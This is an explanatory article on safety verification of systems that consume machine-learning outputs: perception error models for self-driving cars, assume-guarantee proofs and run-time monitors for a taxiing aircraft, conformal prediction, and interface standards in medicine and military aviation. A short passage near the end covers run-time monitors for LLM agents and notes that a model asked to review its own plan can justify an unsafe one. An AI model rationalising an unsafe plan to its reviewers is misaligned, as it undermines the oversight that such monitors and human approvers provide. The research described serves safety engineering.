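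The output was more at fault here than in the Uber crash. The label was wrong, but the driving software seems to have interpreted it as its designers intended, since pulling out of traffic is a reasonable response to a minor side impact.

The software's reliance on that label is also open to criticism. The car had been tracking a pedestrian directly in front of it and lost her at about the moment of a collision. A rule to stay put in that situation would probably have prevented the dragging, even with the wrong label. Axios does not say whether the misclassification came from a trained model or from hand-written rules, so the case is not clear evidence about AI components.

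### Why accuracy misses runs of errors

Developers often measure a detector's accuracy frame by frame. Suppose two detectors each process 200 frames of a pedestrian, at 20 frames per second, and each misses her in 10, for a detection rate of 95%. The first detector's misses are scattered, while the second's are consecutive and leave her undetected for half a second.

Suppose also that the tracking software deletes an object from memory five frames after its last detection. That is long enough to bridge every gap in the first detector's output. With the second detector, the software deletes the pedestrian halfway through the gap and treats her as a new object with no tracking history when she reappears. At 45 mph, the car travels about 33 feet during the gap.

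Let p be the chance that the detector misses an object it detected in the previous frame, and let q be the chance that it detects an object it missed in the previous frame. In the long run, the detector misses the object in a fraction p / (p + q) of frames, and each run of consecutive misses lasts 1 / q frames on average.

| | Scattered misses | Misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| p | 10 / 189 = 5.3% | 1 / 189 = 0.53% |
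| q | 10 / 10 = 100% | 1 / 10 = 10% |
| Share of frames missed | 5% | 5% |
| Average gap | 1 frame | 10 frames |

(The pedestrian is detected in 190 frames, but no frame follows the last one, which leaves 189.)

### Driving with modelled errors

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, estimated these two chances for a real perception system and used them to test driving software. Their perception error model takes the true list of objects in a simulated scene and changes it into a list that the perception system might have produced. They built and used it in four steps:

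1. **Log the errors.** They replayed sensor data from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, through the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system. They then compared the objects it reported with the labelled objects in the collection.
2. **Fit their frequency and duration.** They divided the area around the car into zones by direction and distance, and divided the objects in each zone by how much of them was visible. For each group, they estimated p and q, along with the typical errors in reported distance and direction. Zones with little data borrowed from their neighbours.
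3. **Inject them into a simulator.** The error model replaced both the sensors and the perception software. It removed or displaced objects at the fitted rates and passed the resulting list to Apollo's driving software.
4. **Measure the driving.** They recorded how close the car came to the pedestrian or vehicle in each run, and counted a distance of less than 1 metre as being as serious as a collision.

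They fitted separate models for three sets of sensors and ran each one 500 times in three scenarios. The table shows the share of runs in which the car came within 1 metre.

| Scenario | Camera only | Lidar only | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses in front of the car | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| A slow vehicle is ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first scenario, the camera-only system detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two. It failed because it estimated her position so inaccurately that the driving software did not predict a collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this problem.

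The camera-only car did better when there was a slow vehicle as well as a pedestrian, because two potential obstacles made it drive more slowly. The harm from a perception error therefore depends on how the driving software responds, which is why Piazzoni and colleagues argue that no perception score can easily apply to every driving system.

A fitted model leaves out any kind of error that its designers did not log or include. This one never produces false detections, so it can't be used to test whether the car brakes for objects that aren't there. The nuScenes labels are also available only twice a second, so the ten-frame gap in the earlier example, which lasts half a second, could look like a single missed label.

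Even an error model that fits the logged errors can give misleading results. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) found that error models with a similar fit to the training data led to different behaviour by the driving software. *PEM* accepts an error model as valid only if the simulated car behaves as it would with the real perception system. Checking this for an error model fitted to real data would require physical tests.

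### Injecting faults by hand

Testers can also choose the errors themselves, which is the usual form of fault injection. This lets them test faults that have never appeared in a log. In earlier work, including *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni and colleagues wrote error models by hand to explore variations such as different detection rates.

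A test of this kind could have exposed the fault in Uber's path prediction. The tester gives the software the correct positions of a person walking across a road and changes only the class. The class is always "pedestrian" in the first run, always "bicycle" in the second, and switches between "vehicle" and "other" every half second in the third. If the software predicts a crossing in the first run but a stationary object in the third, it is handling the class changes incorrectly.

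For the Cruise fault, the tester simulates a frontal collision with a pedestrian, reports a side impact to the driving software and checks whether the car moves. Neither test requires images or access to the perception model. Like the test of the garage's booking program, both tests cover only the faults that someone thinks of, and they don't show how often those faults will occur.

### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

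Testing every detector in a driving simulator takes time. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) instead measures how much a detector's errors change the output of a planner, the part of a driving system that decides where the car should go.

Their planner is a neural network trained on recorded trajectories. Given a map and a list of objects, it estimates the probability that the car will be at each position on a grid over the next four seconds. The researchers run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects, then compare the two sets of probabilities:

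PKL = Σₜ Σₓ Pₜ(x) × log [Pₜ(x) / Qₜ(x)],

where Pₜ(x) is the probability of position x at time t given the true objects, and Qₜ(x) is the probability given the detected ones. PKL stands for "planning KL-divergence", after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 if the detector's errors do not change the plan.

Suppose there is only one future moment and the car will either have continued or stopped. With the true objects, the planner gives continuing a probability of 90%. If the detector reports a phantom car in a nearby car park, the probabilities stay the same and the PKL is 0. If it reports a phantom car directly ahead, the probability of continuing drops to 10%, and the PKL is

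0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.76.

A measure that only counted false detections would treat the two phantom cars as equally bad.

Philion and colleagues compared PKL with a standard nuScenes score that experts had designed for driving. They selected 75 scenes in which the two measures gave different answers about which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, and asked online workers to pick the more dangerous set. The workers' choices matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. This is evidence that PKL matches people's intuitions about danger, but it doesn't show that PKL predicts crashes. The researchers also doubted whether all the workers had understood the task.

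PKL also assumes that the planner plans correctly when given the true objects. If a planner ignored everyone outside a crosswalk, a detector that missed all those people would still get a perfect score of 0. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores can change with the planner, and that testers should compare only scores from the same planner. The planner in the 2020 experiments was a stand-in, so a developer who wants to know whether a detector suits a particular car needs to use that car's planner.

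### Finding rare failures

Even a long series of simulations can miss a rare failure. In Piazzoni and colleagues' tests, the lidar car had no close approaches in 500 runs of each scenario, but a car with a true rate of 0.6% per run would also have none in 500 runs about 5% of the time.

*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives a more extreme example. A detector receives 20 images per second and recognises an obstacle in 99% of them. The car crashes only if the detector misses the obstacle for a whole second, which means 20 images in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, so ordinary simulation almost certainly would not find the crash.

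Their solution is to simulate a detector that fails more often at dangerous moments, then correct for having done so:

1. Run 100 simulations with errors close to those of the fitted error model.
2. Select the runs that came closest to a crash.
3. Adjust the error probabilities to make such runs more likely, and repeat for ten rounds.
4. Run a final 100 simulations and multiply each crash by its probability under the original error model divided by its probability under the adjusted one.

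Suppose, for example, that the original model misses an obstacle in 1% of frames and the adjusted model misses it in 50%. Three misses in a crash then multiply the crash's weight by (0.01 / 0.5)³, or 0.000008. A crash that happens easily with the adjusted model may therefore contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

In their test, a simulated car followed another at 70 km/h and had to brake when the other car stopped. The researchers fitted the error model to a detector trained on real traffic images. There were no crashes in 10,000 ordinary simulations, but the adjusted model produced 52 crashes in its final 100 simulations. The estimated crash probability was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ per run. The researchers also tried a detector that failed half the time. It caused 77 crashes in 100 runs, but these crashes were so unlikely under the original model that the estimated crash probability was about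 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is weak evidence that the car is safe. Its standard error is nearly as large as the estimate. More importantly, the error model predicts a miss from the obstacle's type, position and visibility, but not from whether the detector missed it in the previous frame. It therefore doesn't account for the fact that some errors tend to occur in consecutive frames.

If a detector misses 5% of frames independently, the probability that it misses the next 20 is 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. For the detector with long gaps in the earlier table, the probability is 0.05 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.7%. The sampling method finds crashes efficiently, but the accuracy of its probabilities depends on the error model. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their error model also leaves out weather and the time of day.

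### Searching for a single failure

Falsification searches for one case in which the system violates a safety requirement. It can be simpler than estimating the probability of failure when a tester only needs to know whether a failure is possible. Innes and Ramamoorthy cite several falsification methods, including compositional falsification (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2019), which analyses the driving software and the trained model separately before combining the results.

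For an automatic brake, the tester first simulates the car with two imaginary detectors, one always right and the other always wrong. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the car is safe with both detectors, the detector's answer does not matter in that situation.
- If it crashes with both, better perception would not help, and the tester should look at the rest of the system.
- If it crashes only with the wrong detector, safety depends on the detector's answer.

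The tester then searches the third group for images that the real detector gets wrong, and runs the whole system on them. This avoids spending time on detector errors that make no difference, such as a missed car far from the road. If the search finds a crash, the tester has a specific failure to investigate. If it finds nothing, the system may still be unsafe. (Proving that no failure exists requires other methods.)

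The search for images can also be less reliable if they come from a simulator. Piazzoni and colleagues cite research in which models trained on one kind of image, real or synthetic, did not transfer well to the other. A detector may therefore recognise a simulated pedestrian but miss her on a real road, or the reverse. Perception error models avoid this problem because they don't use images, but they can't reproduce failures that depend on details they don't include.

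### Adding the real parts one at a time

No single test covers all these faults, so a developer can start with a simulated system and replace its parts with real ones in stages, a process called incremental integration. If the test scenarios stay the same, the stage at which a failure first appears helps locate its source.

| Stage | What the driving software receives | Where to look if a failure first appears |
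|---|---|---|
| 1 | The true objects in a simulation | The driving software itself |
| 2 | The true objects with injected errors | How the driving software handles imperfect outputs |
| 3 | The real detector's output on recorded drives | Errors the model left out, or a mismatch in format or timing |
| 4 | Live output in a real car on a closed track | The sensors, the brakes or the timing of the whole system |

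In the third stage, the recorded scene does not change when the software decides to brake, so the tester can check the software's decisions but not their consequences. The fourth stage lets the tester check both, but it is slower and covers fewer situations.

Two tests after the Uber crash show what a later stage can add. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake while its own system was driving. Volvo simulated how that brake would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. According to the NTSB, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it showed only what the brake would do with correct information. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, then tested the brake with real sensors by driving a Volvo of the same model towards a moving dummy with a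 bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

Both tests used the Volvo system alone, so they couldn't show whether it would have worked alongside Uber's. Uber and Volvo had considered the two incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system could have misinterpreted the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to assign priority if both systems sent it commands. Before resuming road tests in December 2018, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking system could stay active.

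## Can safe use of a model's output be proved without understanding the model?

Tests can reveal that a receiving system misuses a model's output, but passing them doesn't prove that the system never will. The usual proofs about software don't easily extend to a network with millions of weights and no specification. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids this problem. Engineers prove that the rest of the system is safe as long as the model's outputs meet a stated assumption, then check separately whether they do. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, who used it to check large systems one component at a time.

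Let R be the receiving system, M the model, P the safety property and A the assumption. The basic rule is:

if R satisfies P whenever A holds, and M satisfies A, then R and M together satisfy P.

The first condition concerns ordinary software and machinery, which engineers can often analyse exhaustively. Only the second concerns the model.

### A taxiway with three positions

Suppose an aircraft can be at the left edge, in the centre or at the right edge of a taxiway. At each step, a model estimates the position from a photo. The controller moves the aircraft one position to the right if the estimate is "left", one position to the left if it is "right", and not at all if it is "centre". The table shows where the aircraft ends up.

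| True position | Estimate: left | Estimate: centre | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Centre | Left | Off the taxiway |
| Centre | Right | Centre | Left |
| Right | Off the taxiway | Right | Centre |

Only two of the six possible wrong estimates take the aircraft off the taxiway, and both place it at the opposite edge from where it is. The weakest sufficient assumption is that the model never makes those two errors. Every other entry in the table ends on the taxiway, so if the model never makes them, an aircraft that starts on the taxiway stays there for any number of steps. This completes the proof for the controller and requires no knowledge of how the model works.

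The assumption also supplies part of a specification, which trained models usually lack. It comes from the controller's requirements, so a different controller could need a different assumption.

Checking the model is a statistical problem. Suppose the aircraft spends 200 steps at an edge, with a 0.001 chance of a forbidden error at each step. The model then doesn't meet the proof's condition, although the proof is still valid. If someone puts the aircraft back after each departure, the expected number of departures is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one departure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

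A tester would need to check about 3,000 random photos from the edges and find no forbidden errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than 0.001. Reducing the expected number of departures to one per million journeys would require an error rate of 5 in a billion, and the same test would then take about 600 million photos.

### Deriving the assumption automatically

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading from a photo. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

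The researchers divided both distance and heading into three zones: left, centre and right for distance, and left, straight and right for heading. They then derived the assumption with the network left out:

1. Model the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states, and check that the system is safe when every estimate is correct. This exposes faults in the controller itself.
2. Allow the estimate to take any value at every step, and find all the paths that break a safety limit.
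3. Work backwards from each violation to the last estimate that could have prevented it.
4. Remove the sequences of estimates that lead to violations. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption.

The researchers also turned the result into rules for each true position and heading. If the aircraft is right of centre and heading right, only three of the nine possible estimates are safe: "centre, heading right", "right, heading straight" and "right, heading right". All three make the controller turn left. Across the seven combinations of distance and heading that the aircraft can reach, the rules forbid 24 of the 56 possible wrong estimates.

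These rules give testers a more relevant measure than accuracy. The error rates in the paper imply that TaxiNet identifies "right, heading right" exactly about 31% of the time, but gives a safe estimate about 74% of the time. Accuracy therefore understates how safe the network is with this controller, though an unsafe estimate in about 26% of these cases is still far too many.

The derivation also worked with finer zones. With 101 distance zones, the network could give 303 different estimates, and the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states. The program derived an assumption with 301 states in about 82 seconds.

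### The assumption as a run-time monitor

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption. They suggest instead enforcing it with a monitor that checks each estimate during operation and stops the system before a forbidden one can cause harm.

A monitor for the three-position taxiway doesn't have the aircraft's true position, so it can't check whether an estimate reports the opposite edge. The researchers therefore derived a second assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. For example, an aircraft that starts in the centre moves to the right edge after an estimate of "left". A second "left" would take it off the taxiway, so the monitor stops it there.

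The size of the TaxiNet monitor shows that it works in the same way. It has one state for each combination of distance and heading the aircraft can reach, which makes seven states, or 301 with 101 distance zones. The monitor works out where the aircraft is from its known starting point and the commands that the estimates have triggered, much as a ship's navigator can use speed and direction.

The guarantee holds however wrong the estimates are, but only if the aircraft moves exactly as the model predicts. If it did, the system could calculate the aircraft's position without a camera. A gust of wind or a slippery surface could move the real aircraft to one side, and the monitor would then track the wrong position. Engineers could include uncertain movement in the model, but the monitor would have to be stricter. The researchers note that for some systems, no assumption about the estimates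 alone can ensure safety.

A monitor also has to let the aircraft reach its destination. Using TaxiNet's measured error rates, the researchers found that the chance of a stop tends towards 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. At the published rates, the chance of a stop within the first two estimates is about 8%. In the model, each of these stops prevents a violation, so a more lenient monitor would not help. Stopping is reasonable on a taxiway, but a landing aircraft would need another safe response.

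### From a confusion matrix to a chance of failure

A developer who can't rule out forbidden errors can estimate how often those errors will cause a failure. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this with a confusion matrix, which counts how often a model gives each estimate for each true state. The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, without needing access to its weights. The table shows the results for heading.

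| True heading | Images | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The researchers combined these rates with similar ones for distance, this time in five zones, and a model of the controller and aircraft. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

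P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y),

where α(s, y) is the share of images from state s for which the network gives estimate y, and the sum covers every estimate that makes the controller move the aircraft from s to s′.

For example, suppose an aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. There is a 26.6% chance that the network's estimates make the controller turn it right, mostly because the network often mistakes "straight" for "left". This turn is harmless by itself, but it leaves the aircraft right of centre and heading right. From there, the chance of another right turn, which would break the heading limit, is 3.7%. The chance of both turns is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. Breaking the limit through two left turns is much less likely, so the total risk over two moves is also about 1%.

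PRISM, a program for analysing such chains, calculated the risk of leaving the taxiway over 30 moves in less than a tenth of a second. The error rates are estimates, so the researchers also calculated confidence intervals for the risk, but the program they used for this couldn't get beyond four moves within two hours.

They also tested a guard that uses patterns in the network's inner layers to reject images it is likely to misjudge. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, up from 70% without the guard. With the new error rates, the risk in the two-move calculation falls from about 1% to 0.4%. Unlike the rest of the method, the guard requires access to the network's internals.

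### What the calculation takes for granted

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume their images are independent samples from conditions that will not change. Their Markov chain also assumes that errors at successive steps are independent, which matters when it takes two errors to cause a failure. In the two-move example, the network outputs "left" for 10.7% of the images where the correct answer is "right". If a shadow that causes one false "left" also makes the network repeat it half the time, the risk of breaking the heading limit rises from 1% to about 4.5%, even if the error rates over the whole test set are the same.

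The guard also depends on the photos being independent. The system takes a new photo after each rejection and aborts after ten rejections in a row. Ten straight rejections would be very unlikely if the photos were independent, but low sun could spoil all ten.

Zeros in the confusion matrix also need careful interpretation. The test set had 1,027 images from the two outermost distance zones, and the network never placed any of them on the opposite side of the centre line. If the images are independent, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate of such errors is below about 0.3%. That limit is three times the error rate that led to an 18% chance of departure in the simple example.

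A matrix of error rates pooled across lighting conditions can misrepresent each of them. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) report in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that TaxiNet's accuracy for heading was 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones. They therefore build a separate Markov chain for each condition and link the chains, so that the aircraft's state at the end of a bright stretch becomes its starting state for a dark one.

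They also derive a limit on the probability of failure that holds for any order of bright and dark stretches, so nobody has to predict the order. An expert still has to list the conditions and supply representative images of each. Fog, for example, would need its own chain, and the analysis wouldn't detect its omission.

### Designing a controller around the errors

The analysis so far assumes a fixed controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's error rates to design the controller. In its example, a robot stops at a waypoint and a network predicts whether going on would lead to a collision with another moving machine. The robot can then proceed, or wait and look again. The probability of avoiding a collision must be at least 90%, and the designer also wants to keep the journey short.

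The DeepDECS method first separates the network's more reliable predictions from the rest. One way to do this is to recalibrate the confidence scores by temperature scaling and check whether the top score is at least 0.8. Of 49,000 test cases, 28,843 passed. The table shows how much the meaning of a prediction depends on whether it passes this check.

| Prediction | Collisions among cases that passed | Collisions among cases that failed |
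|---|---|---|
| "Collision" | 64.5% | 24.8% |
| "Clear" | 0.7% | 4.0% |

DeepDECS puts the error rates for both groups into a Markov chain and searches for rules that meet the safety requirement and give the best available trade-offs between safety and time. A rule can also make the robot wait with a certain probability, which allows more trade-offs.

Three simple rules illustrate the trade-offs in the search. In the example, another machine is present 80% of the time and on a collision course in 25% of those cases, and each wait takes 5 seconds. The figures below are calculated from these numbers and the test results, assuming each new look is independent of the last.

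| Rule | Chance of no collision | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 80% | 0 seconds |
| Proceed on any "clear" | 97.2% | 2.3 seconds |
| Proceed only on a "clear" that passed the check | 98.8% | 4.0 seconds |

The first rule doesn't meet the requirement. Either of the others could be the better choice, depending on how bad a collision is compared with the delay. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding checks never makes the set of available controllers worse. They also prove that if no controller could meet the requirements with perfect perception, no controller can meet them with the network. Both results concern the Markov chain, so they don't guarantee the robot's safety if the test cases fail to represent the ones it will meet.

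### Passing on a set of possible answers

A model can also give the controller several possible answers when one would be too uncertain. Conformal prediction does this with a stated probability that the right answer is among them. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on n labelled examples that it did not see in training, and record the score it gives the correct answer in each.
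2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, multiply it by n + 1 and round down to get a whole number k. Use the k-th lowest score as the cut-off.
3. For each new input, return every answer that scores at least as high as the cut-off.

With 825 examples and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 41st lowest score. The set then contains the correct answer at least 95% of the time, averaged over inputs from the same mix as the examples. This holds even if the scores aren't calibrated.

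The controller takes only actions that are safe for every answer in the set. On the three-position taxiway, if the set is "left or centre", the controller must not move left. If the set is "left or right", it has to stay where it is.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft. The robot could not stop moving forward, so some sets left it with no permitted action, which the researchers call being "stuck". Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the sets larger, so the robot failed less often but got stuck more often. At 95%, it completed more runs than a robot that acted on single estimates, but at the higher settings it completed fewer.

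The guarantee for each image is weaker over a whole journey. If errors are independent, the chance that all of 30 sets contain the true position is 21% at 95% coverage (0.95³⁰) and 86% at 99.5% coverage. A missed position doesn't always cause a failure, so these figures are not failure rates. The test images also came from random positions on the taxiway, whereas a working controller visits some positions more than others, so the stated coverage may not apply to the images it receives.

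Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the risk over the whole journey only when perception is perfect. If each permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, and the robot doesn't get stuck, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. At λ = 0.1, the strictest setting they tested, this limit is about 96% over 30 steps, which offers little reassurance. They leave a guarantee for imperfect perception to future work.

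For continuous measurements, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction to bound the model's error, with different bounds for different states. It then calculates every position the system could reach with errors within those bounds and checks whether any is unsafe. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which also replace the model with a range of possible outputs meant to include its real ones. Earlier researchers built such contracts from data for lane-keeping and landing systems, and proved the systems safe for any output in the range. These proofs apply to the real model only where its outputs stay within that range.

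### Proofs about programs that call language models

A language model can return almost any text, so engineers can't build a matrix of every input and output. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes an approach that treats the model as a component that may return any permitted output, and proves properties of the program around it. Păsăreanu and colleagues made the same worst-case assumption about TaxiNet's estimates. Engineers can use this approach to check, for example, that the program follows the rules for using a tool or stops where a person has to approve an action.

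*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) provides noninterference proofs, checked by the proof assistant Lean, for an interpreter that runs such programs and calls the model. Noninterference means that information from a restricted source cannot affect results that are supposed to be independent of it. The guarantee is probabilistic because a language model's answers vary at random. It restricts where information can flow but doesn't show that the model has understood it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes adding probabilities to assume-guarantee reasoning for language-model agents too.

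Other methods check an agent while it runs, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* considers the most technically mature approach. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the contract for a refund agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A monitor can report a permanent violation as soon as the agent exceeds that limit. If the rule is that every request must eventually receive a response, the monitor must treat an unanswered request as pending while the agent is still working.

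The monitor can compare a refund with the limit because both are numbers it can observe. If the agent misreads a complaint and refunds the wrong customer, the amount may still be within the limit. Detecting that error requires rereading the complaint. A second language model could do that, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that this gives no formal guarantee and that a model can justify its own unsafe plan when asked to review it.

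## What can documents, interface standards and laws tell the receiving system?

Suppliers can write down much of what a program needs to know about a model's output. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposes that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each model. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist of properties that a buyer can require of a component and test. The table compares both with what the builder of a receiving system needs to know.

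| What the builder needs to know | A failure without it | Place in a model card | Place in the quality model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each label covers | Phoenix misses a fire labelled "flame" | None set aside | No separate attribute |
| Units | The garage reserves three minutes for a three-hour repair | None set aside | No separate attribute |
| What a score means | A car treats a score of 0.005 as a probability | Decision thresholds and uncertainty | Functional correctness, if the buyer specifies it |
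| Conditions in which the output is valid | A shared threshold misses more cancers on one X-ray device | Intended use, and factors such as equipment | Robustness and domain adaptability |
| Version | An update adds code marks that stop a program from running | Version and date | Replaceability, in part |
| Known failures | A fraud check misses "Nlke" | Caveats, and results for separate groups | Functional correctness and robustness |

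Model cards cover the last four needs fairly well if developers complete them. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation far less often than the section on training.

Lewis and colleagues started with 163 attributes from three international standards and two studies. They merged duplicates, dropped attributes that testers can assess only in a whole system, and ended with 30. Correct interpretation is not on the final list because testing it requires both the component and the system that receives its output. A buyer can still require durations in minutes under "functional correctness", which means meeting requirements that come from the larger system, but only if the buyer thinks to specify the unit.

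When Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners what they test or should test in a model, accuracy and similar measures dominated the answers, and most other properties came up only once or twice. The respondents also rated replaceability among the five least important attributes, although it matters whenever a supplier updates a model. The survey was small and invitation-only, so it gives only a rough picture of practice.

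### What interface standards fix

Unlike a model card, which describes one model, an interface standard sets rules for many components. The table compares standards from hospitals, military aircraft and language-model agents.

| Standard | Format | Meaning | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Results, for medical images | Fixed | Partly fixed, with most codes left to each hospital | Left open |
| A-GRA, for uncrewed aircraft | Fixed | Commands have to work on different aircraft | No rule in its public summary |
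| MCP and A2A, for agents | Fixed | Mostly free text from each supplier | Left open |

### Medical results

Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) publishes rules for connecting hospital systems. IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022) applies DICOM, the standard format for medical images, to the output of image-analysis models. Developers must build each result from a limited set of elements, such as findings, measurements and outlined regions, so that an image viewer does not need new software for every model.

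A standard can prevent misreadings through its rules for recording negative results. When a model finds no sign of a pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung), one DICOM pattern records "Finding: pulmonary embolism" and attaches a second entry, "Presence: absent". A program that overlooks the second entry will read the result as positive. IHE instead requires "Clinical finding not suspected: pulmonary embolism". A program that doesn't recognise this code may miss the result but is less likely to reverse it.

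Measurements have no such protection. IHE lists four ways to record the length of a nodule in the adrenal gland. A supplier can enter the site, the finding and the type of measurement separately, merge the finding with either of the other two, or merge all three. All four versions mean the same thing, but a program that looks for three separate entries would miss the merged ones. IHE recommends one pattern but doesn't require it.

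It also leaves most codes to local agreement, which it calls a key prerequisite for using the profile effectively. The codes for the aorta, for example, range from "left sinus of Valsalva" to "thoracic aorta". A program that searches for "aortic root" would miss a finding coded "left sinus of Valsalva", which is part of the root, much as Phoenix misses "flame". Here, though, the developer can use published maps of how the codes relate.

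A number with a fixed format can still have two meanings. When software marks a region in a medical image, it sometimes gives each pixel a percentage, which is either the probability that the pixel belongs to the region or the share of the pixel that the region covers. If the region is a tumour, 50% could mean either that the pixel may contain no tumour or that the tumour's edge runs through it. A DICOM field specifies which meaning applies, so a program has to read that field before using the number.

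IHE describes estimating confidence as an area of ongoing research. Some models can supply a statistically sound estimate, some only a rough ranking, and some nothing. The profile therefore gives a receiving program no common basis for deciding how much to trust a result.

Suppliers test the profile at events called Connectathons. For a viewer, a human monitor checks on screen that it displays the results as required, according to IHE Europe's *AIR_Test_Data*. For a product that creates results, IHE Europe has separate tests for each type of element, which check the encoding without a second system. None of these tests shows whether another program would act correctly on the result.

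Thirteen suppliers tested the profile between 2022 and 2025, according to a status sheet with entries up to February 2026. IHE noted that nobody had yet tested "result trees", which link related results. It also noted that differences in how suppliers use the profile might force a change that breaks compatibility. IHE's *Radiology (RAD) Domain* page, with entries up to March 2026, still lists the profile for trial implementation.

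Kammerer (2025) reports on a 2024 trial in Trieste, where nine organisations connected eight systems over four days. They found that systems need, among other things, information about which images another system's analysis requires. Jiao, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Radiology Reimagined*, describe annual demonstrations with more than 20 suppliers but leave formal quantitative feedback to future events. The demonstrations show that suppliers can connect their products for a prepared scenario, but they do not measure how often the products misinterpret one another's outputs.

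Some hospitals also lack software that supports the standard formats. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports uneven support among image viewers, and some systems still pass on results as pictures. A radiologist can read these pictures, but other software cannot easily extract the findings. Manufacturers can add private fields to DICOM files, and *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* notes that the standard does not regulate what those fields mean.

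### Uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets (Collaborative Combat Aircraft) separately from the software that flies their missions. Its Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is meant to let any approved software work on any approved aircraft. A-GRA standardises interfaces and supplies reference code, and the aircraft's manufacturer is responsible for integrating the software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

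In February 2026, Defense One reported in *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* that the Air Force had integrated RTX Collins software with a General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI software with an Anduril aircraft. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* page describes a flight in which the Anduril aircraft switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own in mid-air. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that by November, aircraft running Shield AI's software had flown in formation and carried out air combat tactics beyond visual range.

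These flights are good evidence that the aircraft can parse the commands and carry out at least those the tests required. If an aircraft had read feet as metres, the tests would probably have revealed it. The flights are weaker evidence about how much a receiving system should rely on a program's outputs. Suppose two suppliers' programs each report an 80% probability that a radar contact is hostile, but only one program's probabilities are calibrated. Swapping the programs would not change the format, but a system that used the probability to decide when to alert a pilot would need a different threshold.

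A component can also comply with the architecture and still have internal faults. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the loss of an aircraft in April to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

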